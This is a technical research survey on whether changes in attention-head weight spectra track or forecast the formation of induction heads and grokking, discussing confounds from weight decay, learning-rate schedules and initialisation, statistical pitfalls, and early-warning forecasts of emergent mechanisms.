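Weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and the training method can all change the rank of a head's QK or OV matrix even when no circuit is forming. In an ordinary language-model run, weight decay acts too slowly to cause a change as early as induction heads form, but learning-rate warm-up often overlaps with their formation. Many heads also change within the same few hundred steps, so some induction heads will change at the expected time by chance. A fair test therefore has to compare induction heads with other heads in the same layer.

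### Why weight decay lowers the rank of a product

Weight decay has much the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In an attention head, the penalty applies to W_Q and W_K separately, not to the QK matrix.

Suppose a head has a single query weight a and a single key weight b, and their product has to be 4. The pair (4, 1) has a sum of squares of 17, while (2, 2) has only 8. The least possible sum for any positive product s is 2s, because a² + b² − 2ab is a square and can't be negative. The same holds for matrices, one singular value at a time:

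least value of ‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖² for a given QK matrix = 2 (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is called the nuclear norm. Two factors reach the minimum when each stretches the k-th direction by √σ_k, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no lower value is possible.

Weight decay on a single matrix amounts to a penalty on the squares of its singular values, σ², which hardly affects the small ones. When two matrices are multiplied together, decay on both amounts to a penalty on σ itself, where σ is now a singular value of the product. This penalty is as strong for small values as for large ones, so the small ones reach zero first. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked this out for a linear network whose inputs vary equally in all directions. For a target function with singular value s and decay of strength λ, the product ends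 with s − λ, or with zero if s is smaller than λ, while a single matrix ends with s/(1 + λ). The table shows the result for λ = 0.4.

| | Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function to be learned | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Single matrix | 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Product of two matrices | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that, with infinitely small training steps and bounded weights, the penalty on the factors approaches the nuclear-norm penalty exponentially fast. The pressure towards low rank therefore takes effect before the end of training, and how soon depends on the strength of the weight decay.

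### How much weight decay does in practice

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters, varying the weight decay only on the attention weights. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum of all of them. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both the QK and OV matrices, and the common setting of 0.1 gave noticeably lower ranks than no decay.

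Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) hardly changed. With MLP decay held at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay and 11.67 with an attention decay of 0.1. Two models can therefore differ in rank and still predict text about equally well.

Kobayashi and colleagues also saw rank fall under weight decay in a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on a task close to induction. The network reads 20 pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair again, and must output that pair's second token. They did not score the heads or compare the fall in rank with the moment the network learned the task.

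The evidence from LLaMA 2 is weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the sum of squares of each head's factors is close to its minimum, as expected if weight decay acts like a nuclear-norm penalty. But random starting weights of this shape already come within about 1 per cent of the minimum, and plain gradient descent with small steps would keep the factors balanced even without decay.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models with up to 4 billion parameters. In OLMo-2 1B, a weight decay of 0.1 left both the QK and OV products close to full rank by the same 95 per cent measure. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices but left the OV matrices near full rank. In the paper's Llama-2 models, OV rank also stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0, but at higher values it collapsed and performance dropped.

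The size of the decay explains much of this. At each step, decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Over the roughly 14,300 steps of the shorter OLMo-2 runs, decay alone would shrink the weights to about 73 per cent of their original size with λ = 0.1, and to 4 per cent with λ = 1.0.

The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction begins near step 330 in these runs. By then, decay would have shrunk the starting weights by only 0.15 per cent with λ = 0.1 and 1.5 per cent with λ = 1.0, so a sharp fall in rank must have another cause. Decay is a more serious problem when interpreting changes late in training, and in the grokking transformers described earlier, whose weights decayed much faster.

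Stable rank could still have fallen early in OLMo-2, even though the measured ranks are near full. Those ranks use a 95 per cent measure, which, like the 99 per cent count described earlier, hardly changes when a few directions grow.

Decay can also have the opposite effect on other weights. According to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), stronger decay and larger batches both keep the effective rank of the unembedding matrix higher. This matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, is not one of a pair of factors like W_Q and W_K, so the σ² penalty, which penalizes the largest singular values most, may be a better guide to how decay affects it.

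### Warm-up and decay of the learning rate

In Han and colleagues' shorter OLMo-2 runs, the warm-up takes about 1,430 steps, so induction heads should begin to form well before it ends.

Learning-rate warm-up can make a gradual process look sudden. Suppose the learning rate rises linearly from zero over 1,000 steps, and a weight moves in a constant direction at a speed proportional to the learning rate. The distance covered grows with the square of the number of steps, so the weight covers 1 per cent of the total distance in the first 100 steps and half of it in the last 293. A spectrum that depends on the accumulated change would barely move at first and then change quickly, even if nothing special happened.

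Changing the length of the warm-up does not fully separate the formation of induction heads from other learning that affects the spectra. A longer warm-up would probably delay both, so they could still coincide.

Too high a learning rate can cause a fall in rank unrelated to useful learning. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) attributes training crashes to energy concentrating in a few directions of the QK matrix. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate whenever the largest singular value of an update is too large relative to that of the current weights. With this limit, image models and GPT trained stably without warm-up. A sudden drop in stable rank could therefore be the start of a crash, which would soon show in the loss.

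Lowering the learning rate later in training also affects the loss and the spectra at the same time. In one of the GPT-2 runs of Zhang and colleagues, the loss stagnated and the spectra kept changing at a roughly constant rate until the learning rate began to fall at step 3,650. The loss then improved and the spectra changed more and more slowly. A researcher who didn't know the learning rate schedule might think a new mechanism had formed at step 3,650.

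The learning rate schedule may also affect rank. Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 1B with a learning rate that stayed constant until a final decline. Its attention matrices generally had lower rank than those from shorter runs with the same weight decay and a cosine schedule. Longer training does not seem to be the reason, because the public OLMo-2 1B was trained for much longer still, also on a cosine schedule, and its attention matrices are nearly full rank. Han and colleagues conjecture that the schedule is responsible, but they did not test its effect separately.

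### The starting point

A learned direction stands out more when the random starting weights are smaller. In the untrained QK matrix of Pythia 1.4B described earlier, raising only the largest singular value to 3 lowers the stable rank from 68 to 15. If W_Q and W_K had started at half their size, the QK matrix would have started at a quarter of its size, and raising the largest singular value to 3 would give a stable rank of 1.9. The stable rank of the change since step 0 depends less on the starting scale.

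The starting weights need not be random either. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations. They then replaced its token embeddings and output layer, kept everything else, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of English. For comparison, they trained one model from random weights and two that started with other symbolic data, one with bracket languages and one with tasks such as sorting.

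The stable rank of the attention weights fell throughout the logic training, but with the other symbolic data it fell briefly and then levelled off. The three models trained on symbolic data generally began their English training with a lower stable rank than the randomly initialised model, so a low stable rank at an early language checkpoint can predate any exposure to language.

This fall in rank could still come from circuits forming. Symbols in the logic data are renamed at random, so the model has to copy them from the premises instead of memorising them. Induction heads would be useful for that, but Cheng and colleagues did not score heads for induction.

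Starting with lower rank did not reliably improve results. On 17 language tasks, the model that began with logic finished with an average accuracy of 87.4 per cent, against 77.3 per cent for the one that began from random weights. The model that began with sorting and similar tasks also started with lower rank, but finished at 76.8 per cent. Each result comes from a single full run.

During English training, stable rank dropped sharply early and then levelled off in every model, much as it did in Pythia 1.4B. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 2,000 steps. The formula predicts that induction begins near step 930 for their batch size and context length, so the checkpoints can't show whether the drop in stable rank or induction came first.

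### Low-rank training methods

Some training methods save memory by restricting the rank of the weights or of their updates. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods with ordinary training in models of 60 to 350 million parameters. The table gives results for the largest size, where ordinary training reached a perplexity of 19.43.

| Method | How it restricts rank | Spectra of the weights, compared with ordinary training | Perplexity |
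|---|---|---|---|
| GaLore | Projects each gradient onto a few directions | Similar effective and stable rank, but a much smaller gap between the two largest singular values | 19.87 |
| Fira | Adds the rest of the gradient back, rescaled | Largest singular value peaks near 40, against roughly 4 to 7 | 17.40 |
| CoLA | Replaces each weight matrix with two narrow ones and a nonlinear function between them | Lower effective and stable rank | 19.58 |
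| SLTrain | Writes each matrix as a low-rank part plus a sparse part | Lower effective and stable rank | 20.64 |
| ReLoRA | Trains low-rank additions and periodically merges them into the weights | Lower, but above CoLA and SLTrain | 29.99 |

CoLA nearly matched ordinary training in perplexity despite its lower rank, while ReLoRA had higher rank than CoLA and much worse perplexity. Shivagunde and colleagues ran each method once per model size and did not examine individual heads.

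ReLoRA and CoLA also create problems for a spectral alarm. ReLoRA's merges happen on a schedule, so a spectral change that appears in every layer just after a merge probably comes from the method. Because of CoLA's nonlinear function, a head's queries and keys are not fixed linear functions of the residual stream, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose.

### How often would the timing match by luck?

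Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 per cent of all heads in a model have their steepest fall in rank during the interval in which induction heads form. The model has eight induction heads, and six of them fall in that interval. If induction heads were no different from other heads, the chance of six or more would be

28 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6² + 8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.05

The three terms are the chances of exactly six, seven and eight. Six out of eight sounds impressive, but luck alone would produce it about one time in twenty. The answer depends heavily on how many other heads change in the same interval:

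| Share of all heads that change in the interval | Chance that at least 6 of 8 induction heads do |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 55% |

The share could be high early in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the spectra of attention and MLP matrices settled at about the same time, as the fast fall in loss ended. Widely spaced checkpoints raise the share further, because more heads change during a longer interval.

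An average over the whole model can also mislead. If 40 per cent of all heads change in the interval, but 70 per cent do so in the layers that contain the induction heads, the chance of a run passing the test by coincidence is 55 per cent, not 5. Repeating the experiment would not correct this error. Five training runs would still all pass by coincidence about 5 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that heads change independently, which is doubtful for heads that form a circuit. If the eight heads were two groups of four, and the heads within each group always changed together, six or more could fall in the interval only if both groups did. The chance of that would be 0.4², or 16 per cent.

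Trying several measures makes a false match more likely. If ten independent measures each had a 5 per cent chance of a false match, at least one would match falsely about 40 per cent of the time. Measures of the same spectrum overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher should still choose the main measure in advance.

### A head-by-head test

A model the size of GPT-2 small would be large enough for a proper test. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, induction should begin near step 770, so 3,000 steps should cover the transition. The test would have five parts:

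1. **Dense checkpoints.** Save the attention weights and layer-normalisation gains every 10 steps. This takes about 34 gigabytes per run at full precision and gives 86,400 QK and OV matrices.
2. **Labels at each checkpoint.** Score every head for induction, previous-token and duplicate-token attention, and check the labels by ablation. Fix the rule for dating a head's onset before looking at the spectra.
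3. **Comparison within layers.** Keep the date of each head's spectral change and shuffle the induction labels among the heads of the same layer. Suppose 6 of a layer's 16 heads change in the interval, including all 3 of its induction heads. Random labels would do this in 20 of 560 possible ways, or 3.6 per cent.
4. **Several seeds.** Treat each run, not each head, as an independent result, since heads in one run share the same data order and schedule.
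5. **Varied weight decay.** Train with decay of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 on the attention weights and keep it the same elsewhere, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. Vary the length of the warm-up separately.

One run would probably not be enough. Suppose it has five induction heads, 40 per cent of heads change in the interval by chance, and 80 per cent of induction heads would change in it if the signal were real. Four of the five would change by chance too often to count as evidence, so all five would have to change, and that would happen only a third of the time even with a real signal. With 25 induction heads from five runs, 15 changing would be enough, and with a real signal at least 15 would change 99 per cent of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume the heads are independent.

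The comparison should also include heads that change by a similar amount but take on other roles, such as attention sinks. Otherwise the test might show only that heads that learn something change more than heads that don't. A stricter test is whether induction heads that form later in a run also show their spectral changes later.

The runs without weight decay would be especially informative. If induction heads formed as usual but their rank no longer fell, the original fall depended on decay and could not serve as a general sign of the circuit. If the fall became smaller but still happened when each head began to form, decay would affect its size but not its timing. Three levels of decay, two warm-up lengths and five seeds would require 30 short runs, or roughly 80 hours of training on one A100 GPU.

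## Can weights give early warning that a mechanism is about to form?

No published method appears to forecast from weights alone when an induction head will form. The best forecast so far requires running the model on data. In small transformers, a previous-token head formed about 85 per cent of the way through the training that preceded induction. In grokking experiments, the total size of the weights gave early warning in ordinary training runs but failed when the experimenter controlled that size. A useful warning must come before the event and must not appear in runs where the event never happens, and researchers have rarely tested spectral signals on such runs.

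### What a forecast has to get right

Predicting when an event will happen is harder than detecting that it has happened or predicting whether it will happen at all. For example, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues found in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that certain oscillations in the first few epochs of a network's learning curve predict later grokking, but the oscillations alone do not show when it will occur.

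Three numbers describe how good a forecast is:

- **Lead time** is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of negative runs, in which the event never happens, that set off the alarm.
- **Interval coverage** is the share of events that fall inside the range of steps given in the forecast.

A long lead time, a low false-alarm rate and high interval coverage are each easy to achieve if the others are ignored. An alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead, but its false-alarm rate is 100 per cent. A predicted interval that spans the whole run covers every event but gives no information about when any of them will occur.

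Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured this trade-off in small transformers learning modular addition. They tracked the log-probabilities of the correct answers to 100 training examples and fitted a linear rule to how their distribution changed over a short window. They raised an alarm when the rule fitted much worse than usual for that run. They tested this alarm on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

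| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs detected | False-alarm rate | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 92% | 1,774 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 50% | 1,068 |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 25% | – |

The tenfold rule set off the alarm in 10 runs, of which 4 (40 per cent) grokked, compared with 29 per cent of all runs in the test. On another set of seeds, the rule missed every run that grokked.

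A signal that appears long before grokking can also leave its timing uncertain. Xu took one training step on each of two batches, in both orders, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. On the Dyck and SCAN tasks, this difference rose before generalisation in 26 of the 27 networks that grokked. At slow learning rates, it rose when 3 to 10 per cent of the steps to grokking had passed. A rise at step 1,000 could then be followed by grokking anywhere from about step 10,000 to step 33,000.

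### Forecasting induction in 30 small transformers

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applies all three tests to induction. It is a single-author preprint on small models, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Howe recorded predictions and thresholds in a public repository before running the tests, and reports the ones that failed.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages repeat. The distance between repeats varied, so they could not copy by looking back a fixed number of tokens. Howe dated induction to when a model's advantage in predicting repeated random sequences reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

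The alarm went off when any first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10. The models reached this score in almost the same order as they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared.

A threshold on the training loss gave the same rank correlation, even though its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe chose this threshold after seeing the results, so the comparison favored the loss as much as possible. Rank correlation alone can't distinguish the two signals, because even an alarm that always came one step before the event would rank the runs perfectly.

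Howe forecast that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm, and used 15 of the runs to measure the errors of these forecasts. This technique, called split-conformal calibration, sets the width of a forecast interval from past errors. With 15 runs and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the standard version uses the largest error. The resulting intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 other runs, although Howe notes that the calibration was not blind.

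Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same date for all 30 models because they share a batch size and context length. A forecast based only on the range of past events would have 1,750 steps of uncertainty, and the alarm narrowed this about sixfold.

Howe then fixed the alarm and the interval before training two new sets of ten models. The intervals covered all ten events in wider models trained on text with less repetition, and nine of ten in models that learned a different artificial language. These are better tests than the first because conformal calibration guarantees coverage only for new runs that resemble the calibration runs.

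### Runs in which induction cannot form

Howe measured false alarms on 15 runs that trained normally but could not develop induction. Ten models learned the same language without repeated passages, which left them nothing to gain from induction. The other five had only one layer, so they could not form the standard circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

Previous-token heads did not form in the runs without repetition, although Howe had expected them to. They did not form because the next token depended only on the current one, so earlier tokens did not help predict it. These runs therefore could not show what would happen if a model learned to attend to the previous token for a reason other than repetition.

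Howe tested that case with a second language, in which the previous token helps determine the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even without induction. The alarm went off between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs that could not develop induction.

An alarm that required both a high previous-token score and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation fixed the problem. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and perfectly ranked the ten runs that developed induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

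The copying signal probably determined when the combined alarm went off in this language, since previous-token heads could form much earlier for other reasons. Yet in the first language, early copying had almost no correlation with the date of induction (−0.03). Howe concludes from the first language that circuits, not early behaviour, predict the timing, but the second language may be an exception. This matters for a monitor that uses only weights, because it cannot measure copying behaviour directly.

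Across all its tests, the correctly chosen alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If those runs are treated as independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the ten blocked runs in the second language alone, the upper limit is about 26 per cent. It would take 59 such runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5 per cent.

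### A fixed proportion instead of a fixed delay

The 975-step delay depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast that always added 975 steps would have been too early in both cases.

The ratio between the two dates was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to induction, which gives the rule

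step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction near step 5,950, about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate, where all five events fell within the interval.

That interval is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly five times the width of the earlier intervals. The remaining time could be anywhere from 11 to 36 per cent of the time already elapsed. Five successes out of five are therefore weak evidence for a precise rule. However, the five observed ratios ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23, much closer together than the interval required.

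The 80 runs also cover only about eight combinations of language, architecture and training settings, and many differ only in their seeds. The ratio mixes results from two signals, because the runs in the second language use the combined alarm and the rest use the previous-token score alone.

A roughly constant ratio makes sense if changing the learning rate or batch size mostly speeds up or slows down training as a whole. Howe has no tested explanation for why the ratio is 84 per cent. One hypothesis is that induction competes with other learnable patterns for the model's updates, which would delay it in proportion.

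### Weight norm as a clock for grokking

Howe's grokking experiments test a signal that comes from the weights alone, using 466 runs of transformers learning modular arithmetic and MLPs learning to recognise handwritten digits. In ordinary runs with weight decay, the total weight norm can indicate how close the network is to generalising, because it tends to move towards the range in which generalisation occurs.

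Some runs included interventions that changed this relationship. One intervention held the weight norm at a chosen value, and another added a training loss that pulled together the network's representations of examples that should be treated alike. Alarms fitted only to ordinary runs were then tested on forecasting grokking in the altered runs. In the digit classifiers, the weight-norm alarm's median lead time fell to zero.

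Results from one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, reported in Howe (2026), *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, help explain the failure. The transformers generalised quickly when their weight norm was held at about 45. Each increase of 10 in the norm multiplied the time to generalise by at least 31 under ordinary training, but by only 1.22 with the added loss. Two networks with the same weight norm could therefore grok at very different times if only one was trained with the added loss.

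Networks with a higher norm sometimes grokked sooner. In one version, the added loss pulled together only swapped pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. All 15 of these networks grokked, typically 2.7 times sooner than ordinary ones, even though their norm peaked at a median of 103, compared with about 57 for ordinary networks.

More complicated alarms did not necessarily do better. In ordinary runs with new seeds, an alarm that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. But in the altered runs it failed, as did the weight norm. Howe attributes the combined alarm's failure to the extra signals that had kept its false-alarm rate low, because the interventions changed those signals too.

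A probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when negative runs resembled successful ones. The weight norm did not predict the timing by itself, but it was useful as a check on the probe. A combined alarm, which sounded only when the norm was in a range that earlier experiments had linked to generalisation, gave 12,400 steps of warning.

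The comparison by Wang, Ying and Kanamori also separates predicting whether a network will grok from predicting when. Given a random pair of networks, one that grokked and one that did not, the largest weight norm in each run ranked them correctly about 98 per cent of the time. But an alarm meant to predict the timing from the norm never triggered in the test runs, even though they had set its threshold to accept a 50 per cent false-alarm rate on earlier seeds. They caution that a fair comparison would need a separately recalibrated threshold for each signal. Their runs also used different amounts of weight decay, so the norm may partly reflect that setting.

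### Two spectral early warnings

Howe also tested a spectral probe that seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but it failed a planned confirmation test and gave false alarms in new negative runs. Further analysis showed that the probe had mostly detected the experimenter's intervention, which happened to coincide with later grokking.

Howe calls the probe "label-free", meaning that it needs no correct answers, but never specifies whether it used the singular values of weights or of activations. Either would fit the description, because computing activations requires inputs but not correct answers. The probe's failure therefore can't count as a direct test of weight spectra. Weight spectra are still open to the same mistake, because an intervention on the weights or the training loss can change a spectrum directly.

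Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed another spectral warning in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). According to Howe, it is a version of heat capacity calculated from a reduced density matrix, which physicists use to describe part of a larger system. Heat capacity often peaks when a physical system changes phase, so it is a natural candidate for a warning sign. Hennick and Corlouer applied it to four kinds of transition in neural networks.

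Howe objects that the study reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or calibrated intervals, and did not compare the indicator with simpler signals. If so, the study may show that a spectral quantity changes before a transition, but not how often the same change would happen without one. A density matrix is also a different object from a head's QK or OV matrix, so its spectrum would not be evidence that weight spectra give a warning.

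### Can public Pythia checkpoints test a forecast?

Howe looked for the same order of events in public models. In five Pythia models, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion training tokens, when the induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint examined, near 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had risen to 0.93. In two generations of OLMo models, a previous-token head also appeared at an earlier public checkpoint than strong copying.

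These models show which event came first, but Howe argues that they can't be used to test whether an alarm predicts differences between seeds. All five Pythia models developed induction between the same two checkpoints, and Howe says each configuration has only one run.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating the end of an earlier string, when a model first gave the right answer varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

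The extra seeds do not solve the problem for induction heads, which form between Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Among Howe's 30 models, the last to develop induction took only 1.31 times as long as the first. If Pythia's seeds varied by a similar amount, all ten at a given size could easily form induction heads within that gap. Howe's conclusion is therefore probably right for induction heads, but the obstacle is the checkpoint spacing rather than the number of seeds.

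Mechanisms that form later are more promising for early warning. Pythia's later checkpoints are close enough together to test a lead of several thousand steps. Baherwani and colleagues also showed that attention patterns limit when these abilities appear. They inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the previous checkpoint, which recovered most of the missing performance. A change in the QK matrices could plausibly be detectable before such an ability appears, but Baherwani and colleagues did not measure weight spectra.

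The small models that never learned the repetition task could serve as negatives. They have an advantage over Howe's blocked runs because they differ from the successful runs only in their seeds, not in their data or number of layers. But some might have learned the task with more training, so an alarm in one of those runs could be a correct forecast that training ended too soon to confirm.

The event being predicted also needs a careful definition. Baherwani and colleagues used a single example to date when each ability appeared, and found that different examples of the same task could give different dates in the same model. A weight spectrum has only one history per run, so it can't match several dates. A test should therefore use many examples and choose in advance how to combine them into one date.

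### What an alarm based on weights would have to show

Howe's alarm could perhaps be rebuilt without data. In a model that adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, one can estimate how strongly a first-layer head prefers the previous position by multiplying its QK matrix by those vectors. But this uses the matrix's singular vectors as well as its singular values, so it requires more than the weight spectrum, and it would not carry over directly to models with rotary encoding.

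Even an alarm that detected previous-token heads perfectly would give a false warning in Howe's second language, where the previous-token head forms but induction does not follow. A data-free alarm would also need a sign that the rest of the circuit was developing. One candidate is early composition between heads, which Hoogland and colleagues saw in one language model, but nobody has tested it on runs where induction is blocked.

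Howe's blocked runs would be a harder test for an alarm based on falling stable rank, because stable rank would probably fall in many of them too. It fell early in most heads of Pythia 1.4B, even in the first layer. If it also fell in the blocked runs, the alarm would have to use some difference in the size or timing of the fall. Spectral gaps like those that opened mostly after grokking would not help, because they would appear too late to give warning.

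The alarm should also outperform the formula of Aoyama and colleagues and the loss curve, both of which require almost no computation. It must therefore distinguish seeds where the mechanism forms early from those where it forms late before the difference is visible in the loss. It should keep doing so when the weight decay, learning rate or optimiser changes, or its users should know which changes require recalibration.

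A laboratory training one large model can't measure most of this on that model. Each mechanism forms at most a few times, often only once, and the laboratory has no matching run in which it prevented the mechanism from forming. If a warning occurs and the mechanism then forms, the laboratory has one correct warning but still can't estimate how often warnings would be false.

This problem is less severe for forecasts of the loss. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a loss forecast for Marin, a public training run of a model with about 535 billion parameters. The forecast was fixed after 3.84 per cent of training, and its 90 per cent intervals covered the loss at all 14 later checkpoints that the researchers checked. One run provided 14 tests because the loss has a value at every checkpoint, whereas a mechanism that forms once gives only one date to check. The 14 tests are not independent, however,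 since neighbouring losses are similar.

Howe suggests that laboratories do a set of smaller training runs in which they block the mechanism, either by removing the data that reward it or by changing the architecture. They would also need traps, which are runs where part of the mechanism forms for another purpose. The results might not carry over to the large model. In Howe's grokking experiments, thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa.

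A large model contains many heads that never join a given circuit, and researchers can use these to estimate the false-alarm rate for individual heads. That rate would have to be very low. If each head had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm during training and the heads were independent, a model with 144 heads would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and Pythia 1.4B, with 384 heads, would have a 98 per cent chance.
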